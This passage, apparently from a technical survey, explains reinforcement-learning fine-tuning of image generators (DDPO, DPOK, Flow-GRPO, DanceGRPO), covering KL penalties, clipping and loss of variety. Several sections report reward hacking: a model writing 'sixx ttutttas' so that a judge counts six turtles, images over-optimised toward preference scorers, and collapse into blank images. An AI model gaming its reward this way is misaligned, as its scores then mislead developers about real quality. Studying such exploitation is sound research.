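CANDOR, used as the only reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, raised the text-rendering score from 0.63 to 0.70, the ImageReward score from 0.91 to 1.09, and the GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.71. The released SOLACE model scored 0.63, 0.86 and 0.69 on the same measures. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on SOLACE's kind of reward with their own recipe, its GenEval score fell to 0.47 and its images became visibly simpler, with files about a third smaller on GenEval prompts. Kim and Cho had seen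 a more extreme form of this simplification. When they trained on every denoising step, the generator could collapse into making blank images, which they avoided by training only on the later steps.

The evidence for label-free rewards still relies heavily on scorers trained on human labels, and these scorers do not always agree. Both studies use one of them, UnifiedReward, for evaluation. When Lee and colleagues took the model already trained on GenEval scores and trained it further with CANDOR, its ImageReward score rose from 1.12 to 1.28, but its UnifiedReward score fell from 3.27 to 3.20.

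### Biases, and whose taste the scores record

A preference for strong colour is one of the best-known biases. Ma and colleagues used several scorers to pick the best image over repeated rounds of refinement, and the images chosen by PickScore were oversaturated and sometimes did not fit the prompt. Users of Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's training data, usually preferred images made at a high guidance scale, which makes the generator follow the prompt more strongly and also tends to make images more vivid. PickScore may therefore have learned that vivid images are better, much as the summarisation reward model learned that longer summaries are better.

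Other biases favour appearance over content. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that the image PickScore ranks highest is often more attractive than the one CLIP ranks highest, and sometimes less faithful to the prompt. The first HPS also gives less weight than CLIP to how literally an image matches the prompt, and its creators compare this to the alignment tax in InstructGPT.

The prompts are biased towards particular styles. Wu and colleagues examined DiffusionDB, the collection of user prompts that also supplied ImageReward, and found that about 15% name the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mention the art website ArtStation. For HPS v2, they had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts without such words, but acknowledged that this could introduce other biases. Pick-a-Pic also repeats some prompts much more than others. Prompts that appear more than 50 times make up 4.7% of its distinct prompts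 but 34.9% of its examples, so PickScore's training gives examples from frequent prompts less weight.

The judges are also a narrow group. According to the HPS paper, its data represent the taste of a small part of the world's population, mostly experienced Stable Diffusion users on one Discord server. Pick-a-Pic recruited its users through social media. HPS v2 relied on 57 annotators paid in Chinese yuan, 37 of them aged between 25 and 35. Their instructions warn that machine translation may garble names in the prompts, so some annotators apparently judged how well images matched a translation of the prompt. The dataset also neglects logos and graphic design, where professionals apply different standards.

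Averaging over these people hides their differences, as it does in text. *Human Preference Score v2* reports that it is usually impossible to tell whether a split among annotators reflects noise or different aesthetic standards, and its dataset does not record which annotator made each choice. Pick-a-Pic keeps anonymous user identifiers, so individual tastes can be modeled. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, and tests each reward on 50 held-out choices by the same user.

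## How is a policy gradient applied to an image generator?

A policy gradient requires the probability of each output. A language model computes this probability token by token, but there is no practical way to calculate it for a finished image from a diffusion model.

A finished text records every choice the model made, but a finished image does not. A diffusion model normally adds a little fresh noise at each denoising step, so many different trajectories can end in the same image. The probability of the image combines all of them:

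p(x₀ | c) = ∫ p(x_T) × p(x_{T−1} | x_T, c) × … × p(x₀ | x₁, c) dx₁ … dx_T

Here c is the prompt, x_T the starting noise, x₀ the finished image and T the number of steps. The integral covers every possible version of the image at every earlier step, so computing it is infeasible.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Two papers independently applied policy gradients to diffusion models by treating each denoising step, rather than the finished image, as an action. At each step the network predicts a mean and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size, so the probability density of the result is easy to calculate. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) calls its method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) adds a KL penalty to a very similar method.

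| | Text generator | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt and the tokens so far | the prompt, the step number and the partly denoised image |
| Action | the next token | the next, slightly cleaner image |
| Policy | a probability for every token in the vocabulary | a Gaussian with a predicted mean and a fixed spread |
| Reward | one score, after the last token | one score, after the last denoising step |
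| Length of an episode | varies, until the end marker | fixed, for example 50 steps |

The gradient then follows in three steps:

1. The reward depends only on the image at the end of a trajectory, so the average reward over images equals the average reward over trajectories.
2. By the same identity as for text, the gradient of that average is the average of the reward times ∇log p(trajectory).
3. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum with one term for each step and one for the starting noise. The starting noise does not depend on the weights, so its term disappears.

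This gives

gradient = average over sampled trajectories of [ r(x₀, c) × sum over steps of ∇log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

and the integral never comes up. As with text, the reward enters only as a number, so it can come from a preference model, an object detector or even a file size.

It helps to follow a single number in the image. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the network predicts a mean of 0.50 and the sampler draws 0.55. If the finished image scores well, the update moves the predicted mean towards 0.55, so that the network does on purpose what the noise did by chance. If the image scores badly, the update moves the mean away from 0.55. Say it has moved to 0.52. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then

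(0.05² − 0.03²) / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.08

and the ratio is about 1.08. A real image consists of many thousands of numbers, and the ratio for a whole step is the product of one such factor for each.

Both teams put this ratio into PPO's clipped objective with a limit of 0.0001. PPO commonly uses 0.2, but Black and colleagues found they needed a far smaller limit. In the one-number example, the mean could move by only about 0.00002 before clipping took effect.

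### What DDPO and DPOK achieved

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4. In each round, the model generated 256 images, each in 50 denoising steps, and was then updated four times, each time on a quarter of the images. A simpler variant with one update per round, which needs no importance-sampling ratio, did slightly worse. Instead of a value function, DDPO uses a running average of the rewards for each prompt as its baseline. It subtracts this baseline from the reward and divides the result by a running standard deviation.

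Stable Diffusion relies on guidance, which adds a complication that the text pipeline doesn't have. Guidance mixes the network's prediction for the prompt with its prediction for no prompt. When the team trained only the prediction for the prompt, in a test with a supervised method, the images deteriorated after the first round, probably because the mixture no longer suited the changed network. They solved this by keeping the guidance strength constant and training the mixed prediction.

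They tried four rewards:

| Reward | Training prompts | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| small file after JPEG compression | 398 animals | remove backgrounds and smooth what remained |
| large file after JPEG compression | 398 animals | add fine noise and sharp edges |
| aesthetic predictor | 45 common animals | make artistic drawings in place of naturalistic images |
| match between the prompt and a vision-language model's description | 45 animals, each with 3 activities | follow the prompt more closely, in a cartoon-like style |

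File size is a useful test because captions hardly ever mention it, so users can't specify it in a prompt. With the aesthetic reward, the average score for the prompt "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after training on 20,000 scored images.

The effects carried over to prompts outside the training set. Aesthetic scores rose almost as much for 38 unseen animals as for the training animals, and rose less for 50 everyday objects such as toasters. The model trained to draw animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes also got better at drawing them taking an exam. Before training, the model never succeeded on some of the training prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". It would have learned nothing from such a prompt alone, and improved on it only because it was also learning from other prompts.

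The policy could also exploit the reward. When a prompt specified how many animals to draw, the model sometimes wrote that number in the image and drew the wrong number of animals. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and the vision-language model accepted it as showing six.

Fan and colleagues used ImageReward, the scorer trained on human rankings, which brought their method closer to the full pipeline of Stiennon and colleagues. Most of their experiments trained a separate model for a single prompt, such as "A green colored rabbit" or "Four wolves in the park". For another of these prompts, "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to produce pictures of whiskey because a whiskey brand has that name. After training, the model drew flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

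They also trained on two larger sets of prompts:

| Training prompts | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 captions from COCO | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| 183 prompts from DrawBench | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

These scores are for new images made from the training prompts, and ImageReward was also the training reward. They show that the optimisation worked without making the images less attractive, but they are weak evidence of how the model performs on other prompts. Fan and colleagues also report that training on many prompts took longer and needed more tuning.

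These runs used a value function trained to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image. It had also helped on single prompts. For example, the score for "A dog on the moon" was 1.51 with it and 0.86 without it.

### Making a deterministic sampler random

Most leading image generators have since moved to flow matching, where the method breaks down. In the common version, called rectified flow, training mixes an image x₀ with noise x₁ in the proportions

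x_t = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × x₁

and the network learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity back to t = 0. Apart from the starting noise, nothing is random.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, identify two difficulties. Without randomness in a step, there is no Gaussian from which to read off a probability, and the alternative ways to calculate one are expensive. The policy also can't explore, because the same starting noise always leads to the same image. Their solution is to add noise at every step and to correct for it, so that the partly denoised images have the same distribution at each time t as before. With a step of size Δ, the new rule is

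x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ × [ v + (σ² / 2t) × predicted noise ] + σ√Δ × fresh noise

where the predicted noise is x_t + (1 − t)v and σ sets how much randomness to add. Each step removes somewhat more of the old noise than the original sampler would, and then puts new noise in its place.

A simple case shows why the two changes cancel. Suppose that an image is one number and every training image is 0. Then x_t is t times the noise and has variance t². To first order in Δ, the original velocity reduces this variance by 2tΔ, which is correct because the variance should fall to (t − Δ)². The extra removal reduces it by a further σ²Δ, and the fresh noise adds σ²Δ back. Liu and colleagues prove the general case from the equation that describes how a probability distribution changes under drift and noise.

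The random sampler matches the deterministic one exactly only when the steps are infinitely small. With 40 steps, their images look the same, but with 10 steps the random sampler's images have shifted colours and blurred details.

Training also depends on the amount of noise, σ. The team set σ to a × √(t / (1 − t)) and tried several values of a. The best was 0.7. At 0.1, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Much higher values ruined the images, which then received no reward, and training failed.

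Once the sampler is random, each step is again a Gaussian and the earlier formulas apply. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative, FPO, which keeps PPO's objective but replaces the probability ratio with a substitute computed from the flow-matching loss, so it never needs an exact density.

### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

Flow-GRPO generates groups of 24 images for the same prompt and calculates advantages within each group, as GRPO does for text. Every denoising step in a trajectory gets the same advantage.

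Liu and colleagues used this to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for composition, text rendering and human preference. They kept a KL penalty, and got the following results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, all skills | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, spatial position only | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval with 20 kinds of object left out of training | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Drawing 5 or 6 objects after training on 2 to 4 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
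| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

PickScore was trained on human choices with a Bradley–Terry loss, so the difference between two images' scores predicts how often people would choose one over the other. For a difference of 1.59 points, the prediction is that they would choose the higher-scoring image 83% of the time. PickScore also supplied the reward, so the training may have exploited errors in its predictions.

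The middle rows are better evidence of learning. The training prompts never asked for more than four objects, so the model could not have memorised how to draw six, yet its success rate nearly quadrupled, though it still failed about half the time. The model trained for composition also improved on a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships. Its score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, although its score for textures fell slightly.

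Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, developed a similar method at about the same time. It covers both diffusion and flow-matching models, and video as well as images. The team always trained on more than 10,000 prompts, where they say that DDPO and DPOK became unstable beyond about 100. (Black and colleagues had managed 398, but each of those only named an animal.)

All the images in a DanceGRPO group start from the same noise. When each sample started from different noise, training on video became unstable and the model exploited the reward. With the same starting noise, differences in reward within a group can only come from the noise added during denoising, which is the part the policy gradient can assign credit to.

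The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, a stronger flow-matching model, with the preference scorer HPS v2.1 as the reward, and then with HPS v2.1 and CLIP together:

| Model | HPS v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| trained on HPS v2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| trained on both | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| FLUX | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
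| trained on HPS v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| trained on both | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training FLUX on the preference score alone made it worse at following prompts, as measured by both CLIP and GenEval, and the team describes the resulting images as "oily". When the team added CLIP as a second reward, the preference, CLIP and GenEval scores all ended above their starting values. Because the two reward scorers use different scales, the team calculated a separate advantage for each and added the two together. In a test on 240 prompts, human artists preferred the trained FLUX to the original.

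When Xue and colleagues ran DDPO on Stable Diffusion, it raised the HPS v2.1 score only to 0.297, compared with 0.365 for their own method, DanceGRPO. On a flow-matching model, DDPO's training always diverged. They partly credit DanceGRPO's better results to comparing images within a prompt, whereas they say DDPO compares images across all prompts. But Black and colleagues, who developed DDPO, kept a separate running average of the reward for each prompt. The difference may be that a running average needs the same prompt to come up often, which happens with 45 animals but not with 10,000 prompts. Xue and colleagues generated 12 images per prompt, so they could compute a baseline from those images the first time a prompt appeared.

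### Paying for the samples

A policy gradient needs fresh samples, and generating each image takes many passes through a large network. DDPO runs 12,800 denoising steps in each round before updating the model. Flow-GRPO would need 960 steps for a group of 24 images if it used the model's usual 40 steps per image.

Liu and colleagues cut this to 240 by training on images made in 10 steps, and went back to 40 steps when testing the model. Training became more than four times faster and reached the same reward. The 10-step images are visibly worse, but training still works, presumably because images in a group have similar flaws and the advantage depends only on how they compare. Going down to 5 steps gave no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed training.

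DanceGRPO reduces the compute needed for each update by training on a random 60% of the steps in each trajectory. It also tests generating up to 256 images per prompt and training on only the 8 best and 8 worst. The model then learned faster per update, but each update took so much more compute that DanceGRPO leaves this as an option. *OP-GRPO* (2026) aims to learn more from each image by training on samples from earlier versions of the policy, using probability ratios to correct for the mismatch with the current one.

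Even with these savings, training takes many GPUs. Liu and colleagues used 24 A800 GPUs even though they trained only a small set of added weights. Xue and colleagues used 8 H800 GPUs for Stable Diffusion and 32 for FLUX.

### Which denoising step deserves the credit?

A good final score doesn't show which steps were good. PPO for text uses a value function to divide the credit among steps, but Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO have no value function and give every step the same credit. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this matters more for images than for text.

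One is that the steps do different jobs. Most of the energy in a natural image is in its broad shapes, while noise is equally strong at every scale. At time t, the ratio of signal to noise for detail of spatial frequency k is

((1 − t) / t)² × 1 / k^α

where α is positive, so finer detail always has a lower ratio. Near t = 1 only the broadest shapes stand out from the noise, and the early steps therefore settle the layout. Finer detail emerges as t falls. The other reason is that later steps can repair earlier mistakes. If an early step gives an object the wrong colour and a later one corrects it, a high final score reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

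Their method estimates the final image's score from each point in denoising by finishing the image with a few deterministic steps and giving the result to the reward model. It then credits each denoising step with the resulting change in score. Suppose the predicted image scores 0.30 at the start and then 0.70, 0.50 and 0.90 after three steps. The gains are +0.40, −0.20 and +0.40. They add up to the total improvement of 0.60, so raising their sum also raises the final score. Flow-GRPO would give all three steps the same advantage, including the second, which lowered the score.

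This is the λ = 0 case of generalised advantage estimation, with the score of a predicted image in place of the value function's prediction. As in that case, the credit is inaccurate when the prediction is.

In *DenseGRPO*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same gains and tested this weakness directly. When they predicted the finished image in a single jump, the method did worse than plain Flow-GRPO, probably because reward models are trained on clean images and a single jump produces a poor one. Completing all the remaining steps gave the best results. This increased the compute for 20 training updates from 11 to 19 GPU-hours, but the model still learned more in the same total time. Savani and colleagues settled on five deterministic steps for each prediction, and they can run the predictions in parallel.

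Savani and colleagues normalise gains over all steps together, while Deng and colleagues normalise them at each step separately. Savani and colleagues found that early steps produce the largest gains, and their approach preserves the greater weight of those steps. They argue that normalising each step separately would amplify noise in the late steps, where little changes. Neither paper's main comparisons show which approach is better, since the methods also differ in how they add noise. In tests by Xue and colleagues, the first 30% of steps contributed most to learning, but training on those alone gave worse results than training on all of them.

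Step-by-step scores also exposed a fault in Flow-GRPO's sampler. At its usual noise level, nearly every trajectory lost reward at one of the last steps, so there were hardly any good examples to learn from there. Deng and colleagues therefore set the noise separately for each step, raising it while gains and losses are about equally common and lowering it otherwise.

With both changes, and otherwise the same settings as Flow-GRPO, PickScore rose from 23.31 to 24.64. The improvement was much smaller on GenEval (0.95 to 0.97) and text rendering (0.92 to 0.95), where there was little room to improve. The model trained on PickScore also did better on two scorers it had not trained on, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but slightly worse on DeQA, which measures distortion and damaged texture. Savani and colleagues likewise report faster learning and a higher final reward than Flow-GRPO.

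### What the model learns

A GenEval score of 0.95 could mean that the model has learned to draw scenes it could not draw before, or only that it now reliably draws what it used to draw occasionally. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, measured these two effects separately for the published Flow-GRPO model. They generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts outside its training data, before and after training, and measured how often a single image was correct and how often at least one of the 32 was. Their scoring rule is stricter than GenEval's because it requires exactly the right number of objects.

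| Skill | One image, before | Any of 32, before | One image, after | Any of 32, after | Original images needed to match one new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Colours on the right objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |
| Spatial position | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | more than 128 |

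On the first four skills, the original model could already solve almost every prompt within 32 attempts, and training mainly made success more frequent. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening. A user could get much the same result by generating several images with the original model and keeping the one the checker scores highest, though this takes several times as much computation per picture. For all the skills except spatial position, choosing the best of 8 original images recovers 90% of the improvement.

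Spatial position is different. The original model never solved 31 of the 100 position prompts in 32 attempts at each. The trained model solves these 31 prompts 93% of the time, as often as it solves the other 69. They are ordinary prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". When the original model drew both objects for one of them, it arranged the objects correctly only 5% of the time, compared with 98% for the trained model. Zhang and Liu call this unlocking. Position prompts account for 35% of the total gain across all six skills.

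They attribute the difference to how the method explores. A language model can learn to spread its probability over more tokens when it is uncertain. A flow-matching policy under Flow-GRPO can change only the mean of each step because the noise level is fixed, so it can't search more widely on a prompt where every attempt fails. If the model succeeds on a prompt once in 50 attempts, about 62% of groups of 24 images contain no success, and the model learns nothing about the missing skill from those groups.

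Training on some prompts can still improve the model's results on others, as with the dolphin on its bike. Words such as "left of" seem to have had little effect on the original model's images for any prompt. Some position prompts succeeded anyway, and the model learned something from those successes that applied to all position prompts. Position prompts also made up 41% of the training samples. In further runs with some kinds of object held out, sharpening came first. Prompts that had never succeeded began to succeed only after the model had trained on 44,000 to 78,000 images for position prompts, first with familiar objects and later with the held-out ones.

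Flow-GRPO training with a KL penalty can leave a failure specific to one phrase uncorrected. Given the prompt "a purple bear", the original model draws a purple toy, which GenEval marks wrong because its detector labels it a teddy bear. The Flow-GRPO model still draws the toy. A version trained without the KL penalty draws a bear that the detector accepts, but always in the same pale style.

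## Does the KL penalty protect image quality?

The KL penalty kept the model from drawing everything in one pale style, but it also preserved the model's mistake of drawing the purple bear as a toy. Both effects depend on what the penalty measures, which can't be the same for an image generator as for a text model.

### Comparing steps instead of images

The text penalty compares the probabilities of finished responses, but the probability of a finished image is infeasible to compute. Fan and colleagues consider finished images the sensible thing to compare, but DPOK, their method, penalises a quantity they can compute. At every denoising step both models give a Gaussian, so the divergence at that step has a simple formula. The sum of these divergences is an upper bound on the one they wanted:

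KL(finished images) ≤ sum over steps of the average KL between the two models' Gaussians

Each average is over the partly denoised images that the policy produces. The proof has three steps:

1. A finished image is the last part of a trajectory. Ignoring the earlier parts can only make two models harder to tell apart, so the divergence between their images is at most the divergence between their trajectories.
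2. The probability of a trajectory is a product, with one factor for the starting noise and one for each step. Both models draw the starting noise from the same distribution, so that factor cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over steps.
3. Averaging each term of the sum over the policy's trajectories gives the divergence at that step.

The inequality comes entirely from the first step of the derivation. The gap measures how much the two models differ in the routes they take to the same image, and it can account for the whole bound. Suppose an image is one number, and the reference model's last two steps only add noise. If the policy also adds 0.02 at one step and subtracts 0.02 at the next, both models produce the same distribution of finished images, but the penalty counts both shifts. Text has no such gap, because a finished text contains every choice the model made. Fan and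 colleagues do not measure how loose the bound is in practice.

DPOK also simplifies the gradient of the KL penalty. Changing the policy at one denoising step alters the divergence at that step, but it also changes the partly denoised images that later steps receive, and the divergence at those steps may be larger. DPOK ignores this effect on later steps to save computation, and Fan and colleagues report that the penalty works well without it.

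### Why text coefficients do not transfer

The two Gaussians at a step have the same variance and differ only in their means, so the divergence is

KL at one step = ‖policy's mean − reference model's mean‖² / (2 × variance)

where the numerator adds up the squared differences over all the numbers in the image. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the policy shifts each mean by 0.02. The cost is 0.0004 / 0.02, or 0.02 nats per number (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Stable Diffusion v1.5 denoises a compressed version of the picture, which for a 512-by-512 image has 16,384 numbers. The step therefore costs about 328 nats, far more than the 14 to 18 nats by which the summarisation policies had moved over a whole summary.

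At the β of 0.05 used for summaries, this one step would reduce the reward by 16.4 points, ten times the gain in ImageReward score that DPOK achieved on "Four roses". Fan and colleagues weighted the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, which corresponds to a β of 0.001. When training on many prompts, they used a tenth of that β.

Coefficients do not transfer between image methods either. DPOK sums the divergences over the steps, while Liu and colleagues average them in Flow-GRPO, and so do Kim and Cho, who build on it. Code may also average over the numbers in the image. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) note in *λ-Controlled GRPO* that Flow-GRPO code usually does this for log-probabilities, although the formulas call for a sum. The same averaging in the KL term would turn 328 nats into 0.02. The KL coefficient in the released Flow-GRPO configuration is 0.04, which matches DeepSeekMath's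 only by coincidence.

The penalty also varies in strength over the course of denoising. Putting Flow-GRPO's noise schedule into the formula gives a cost at time t proportional to

((1 − t) / t) × ‖policy's velocity − reference model's velocity‖²

With steps of equal size, the same change in velocity adds 81 times as much to the KL penalty at t = 0.1, near the finished image, as at t = 0.9, near pure noise. The penalty is therefore weakest at the early steps, which determine the layout.

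### Training with and without the penalty

Fan and colleagues tested the KL penalty on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", and scored 50 images from each model. With the penalty, the model scored well on both ImageReward, its training reward, and the aesthetic predictor. Without it, some images had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. This is weak evidence because it comes from one prompt and automatic scorers.

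Black and colleagues trained without a KL term and still got higher scores than DPOK on the four prompts in DPOK's main comparison, including the green rabbit. The images still looked good at 20,000 scored images, where Fan and colleagues had stopped, but by 25,000 the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" had begun to fall. The two teams used different learning rates and other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but it suggests that a short run can end before the penalty is needed. For their example images in other experiments, Black and colleagues picked by hand the last checkpoint before quality declined. They cite the finding by Gao and colleagues that, in text, a KL penalty may do no more than stop training early.

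Flow-GRPO provides the best comparison, because Liu and colleagues trained for three tasks with and without the penalty. They measured the task scores on each task's own test prompts and the other scores on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts:

| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | Aesthetic score | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
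| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty prevented nearly all the damage while barely lowering the task score. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is not equivalent to early stopping, since the two GenEval models reached the same score with very different image quality. Gao and colleagues found otherwise for text, perhaps because the rewards were different. An object detector gives the maximum score to any picture of four clocks, regardless of how good it looks. Many policies therefore get the same reward, and the penalty favours the one closest to the original model.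 In the text experiments, the proxy and the gold reward model both measured overall quality, so it was much harder to raise one score without affecting the other.

The penalty slowed learning, so Liu and colleagues had to train longer to match the reward of the runs without it. They tuned the coefficient to keep the KL divergence small and nearly constant, but the model still exploited the reward on some prompts.

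### Recognising over-optimised images

Over-optimisation degrades images in ways that depend on the reward. When Black and colleagues rewarded large files, the model eventually produced pure noise. Optimising for preference scorers tends to produce saturated colours, an oily finish or a single repeated style. When a reward checks only objects or lettering, the rest of the picture can deteriorate, as the DeQA score of 2.77 shows.

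The training reward keeps rising throughout, so developers need another measurement. They usually score the images with models that weren't used in training, as Black and colleagues did with the aesthetic predictor for the wolves. This works only if the second scorer has different weaknesses. In the PickScore runs, all four quality and preference scores were above the original model's even without the penalty. But the images had converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues suspect that the scores didn't reflect this because they overlap with PickScore. Even without that overlap, a scorer that rates one image at a time can't detect repetition.

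Averages over prompts can hide damage too. Zhang and Liu compared the two released GenEval models on 553 prompts, with 32 images for each. The overall success rates were 91% with the penalty and 92% without it, but the rates on 117 individual prompts differed by more than 10 percentage points, in both directions. Without the penalty, ten prompts fell more than 10 points below the original model, compared with one prompt when the penalty was on. Some of the largest differences were:

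| Prompt | Original model (of 32) | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |

When asked for a brown orange, the original model and the one trained with the KL penalty kept drawing orange-colored fruit. The model trained without the penalty drew a dried slice of orange, which the detector accepted.

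### How images lose their variety

The penalty reduces the loss of variety but doesn't prevent it. Zhang and Liu compared eight images of each prompt by measuring the distances between their features, as extracted by the vision network DINOv2. Training with the penalty reduced the average distance from 0.36 to 0.24. The distance also fell among correct images alone, from 0.34 to 0.24, so the overall drop isn't just due to having fewer failed images, which are more varied, though that could explain some of it. Across all images, the distance fell most on prompts about spatial position, where the trained model repeats one layout.

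In text, part of the KL penalty rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. A denoising step has a fixed amount of noise, so its entropy and this part of the step-wise penalty are constant. Zhang and Liu explain that the images can become alike even though the amount of noise stays the same, because the network can learn to turn many different noise samples into the same picture.

In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) trace the loss of variety, which they call mode collapse, to the early denoising steps. They used DDPO to fine-tune a face generator on the aesthetic predictor, then compared 1,000 images from before and after. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new images clustered tightly around the original model's highest-scoring face. In another test, they started each image with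 the fine-tuned model and switched to the original partway through. Changes at the noisiest steps affected the result most.

To fix this, they leave those steps out of much of the training. They add noise to a finished image up to an intermediate step and train the model only from there onwards, so the overall structure stays the same and the policy explores the details. The starting point varies during training. They report that this preserves variety better than DDPO without lowering the average reward.

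The approach seems better suited to a reward for attractive detail than to one for layout. To learn to put a cup to the left of an umbrella, a model must change its early steps, and those steps contributed the most to learning in the DanceGRPO experiments. For a given change in velocity, the KL penalty in Flow-GRPO is also smallest at those steps, which may be one reason the penalty did not keep the layouts varied.

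### When clipping stops working

PPO's clipping is supposed to limit each update, with or without a KL penalty. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang et al., 2025) argues that clipping often fails to do this in flow-matching models. Its central observation is that the probability ratios drift below 1, by different amounts at different denoising steps.

This makes the clipping lopsided. If nearly all ratios are below 1, the policy can keep moving towards high-scoring images without reaching the upper limit, while updates away from low-scoring images reach the lower limit early. Errors in the reward model then have more influence, because the images it overrates are among the high-scoring ones.

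Wang and colleagues explain the drift with a formula. Let λ be the squared distance between the new and old means at a step, measured in units of the noise's standard deviation. This is twice the KL divergence between the two policies at that step. For trajectories sampled from the old policy,

log ratio at one step has mean −λ/2 and variance λ

The ratio itself still averages 1, because a few large values balance many small ones. But averaging the log-probability over the numbers in an image removes this balance. If the old and new policies differed by the earlier shift of 0.02, with noise of 0.1, the full log ratio would centre on −328, so the ratio would be practically zero and useless for training. After averaging over 16,384 numbers, the log ratio centres on −0.02 with a standard deviation of only 0.0016. Nearly every ratio is then close to 0.98, whatever the image's advantage.

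They found the same pattern in a small test model. At the last step, λ averaged over the numbers was 0.0054, which predicts a mean log ratio of −0.0027, the value they measured. With the clip limit of 0.0001 in the released Flow-GRPO configuration, a typical ratio in that test would already be well below the lower limit.

GRPO-Guard corrects the problem by normalising the measured ratios separately at each step and reweighting the gradients. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the correction from λ, which takes little computation to estimate from the means that the sampler already produces. They also reduce the weight of any step whose λ exceeds a set budget. They report better text accuracy and a higher preference reward than the strongest earlier stabiliser. Their method trains on both quantities, so these gains do not show that it protects anything else. Like clipping, both corrections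 limit only the distance from the policy that generated the current batch, not the distance from the original model.

### Changing where the penalty applies

The KL penalty preserved the original model's mistake on the brown orange prompt, but on the white sandwich prompt it protected a skill that training would otherwise have destroyed. The two prompts need different treatment, but a single coefficient applies to both.

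GARDO, which Zhang and Liu list among the methods proposed against loss of variety, applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward is uncertain. Where the reward is reliable, the policy can then improve without being penalised for moving away from the reference model. However, unreliable rewards are hard to recognise. Disagreement between several scorers is one possible sign, but if they all made the same mistake, the penalty would not be applied.

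DDRL measures the divergence on real data instead of the policy's own images. Like the forward KL divergence used for text, this divergence increases when the policy stops producing some of what is in the data. Suppose the data contain 100 equally common styles and the policy uses only one of them. The divergence between the distributions of finished images is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, if it is averaged over the policy's images, and a large enough reward can outweigh that. It is infinite if averaged over the data, because the policy gives no probability to the other 99 styles.

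This divergence is also easier to train on. Apart from a constant, it is minus the average log-probability the policy gives to real images, and the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model is a bound on that. In effect, the model continues its original training alongside reinforcement learning, much as Ouyang et al. mixed pretraining text into PPO for InstructGPT. The policy is then kept close to the real images rather than to the reference model, so the result depends on whether those images have the quality and variety the developer wants to keep.

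## Can image generators learn from preferences without policy gradients?

DDRL uses a diffusion model's ordinary training loss to limit how far reinforcement learning can move the model. The same loss can also train the model on preferences by itself, if the developer gives good images more weight than bad ones. Three of the four main alternatives to policy gradients build on this loss. The fourth passes gradients from the reward model straight into the generator and has no direct counterpart in text.

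### Training more on the good images

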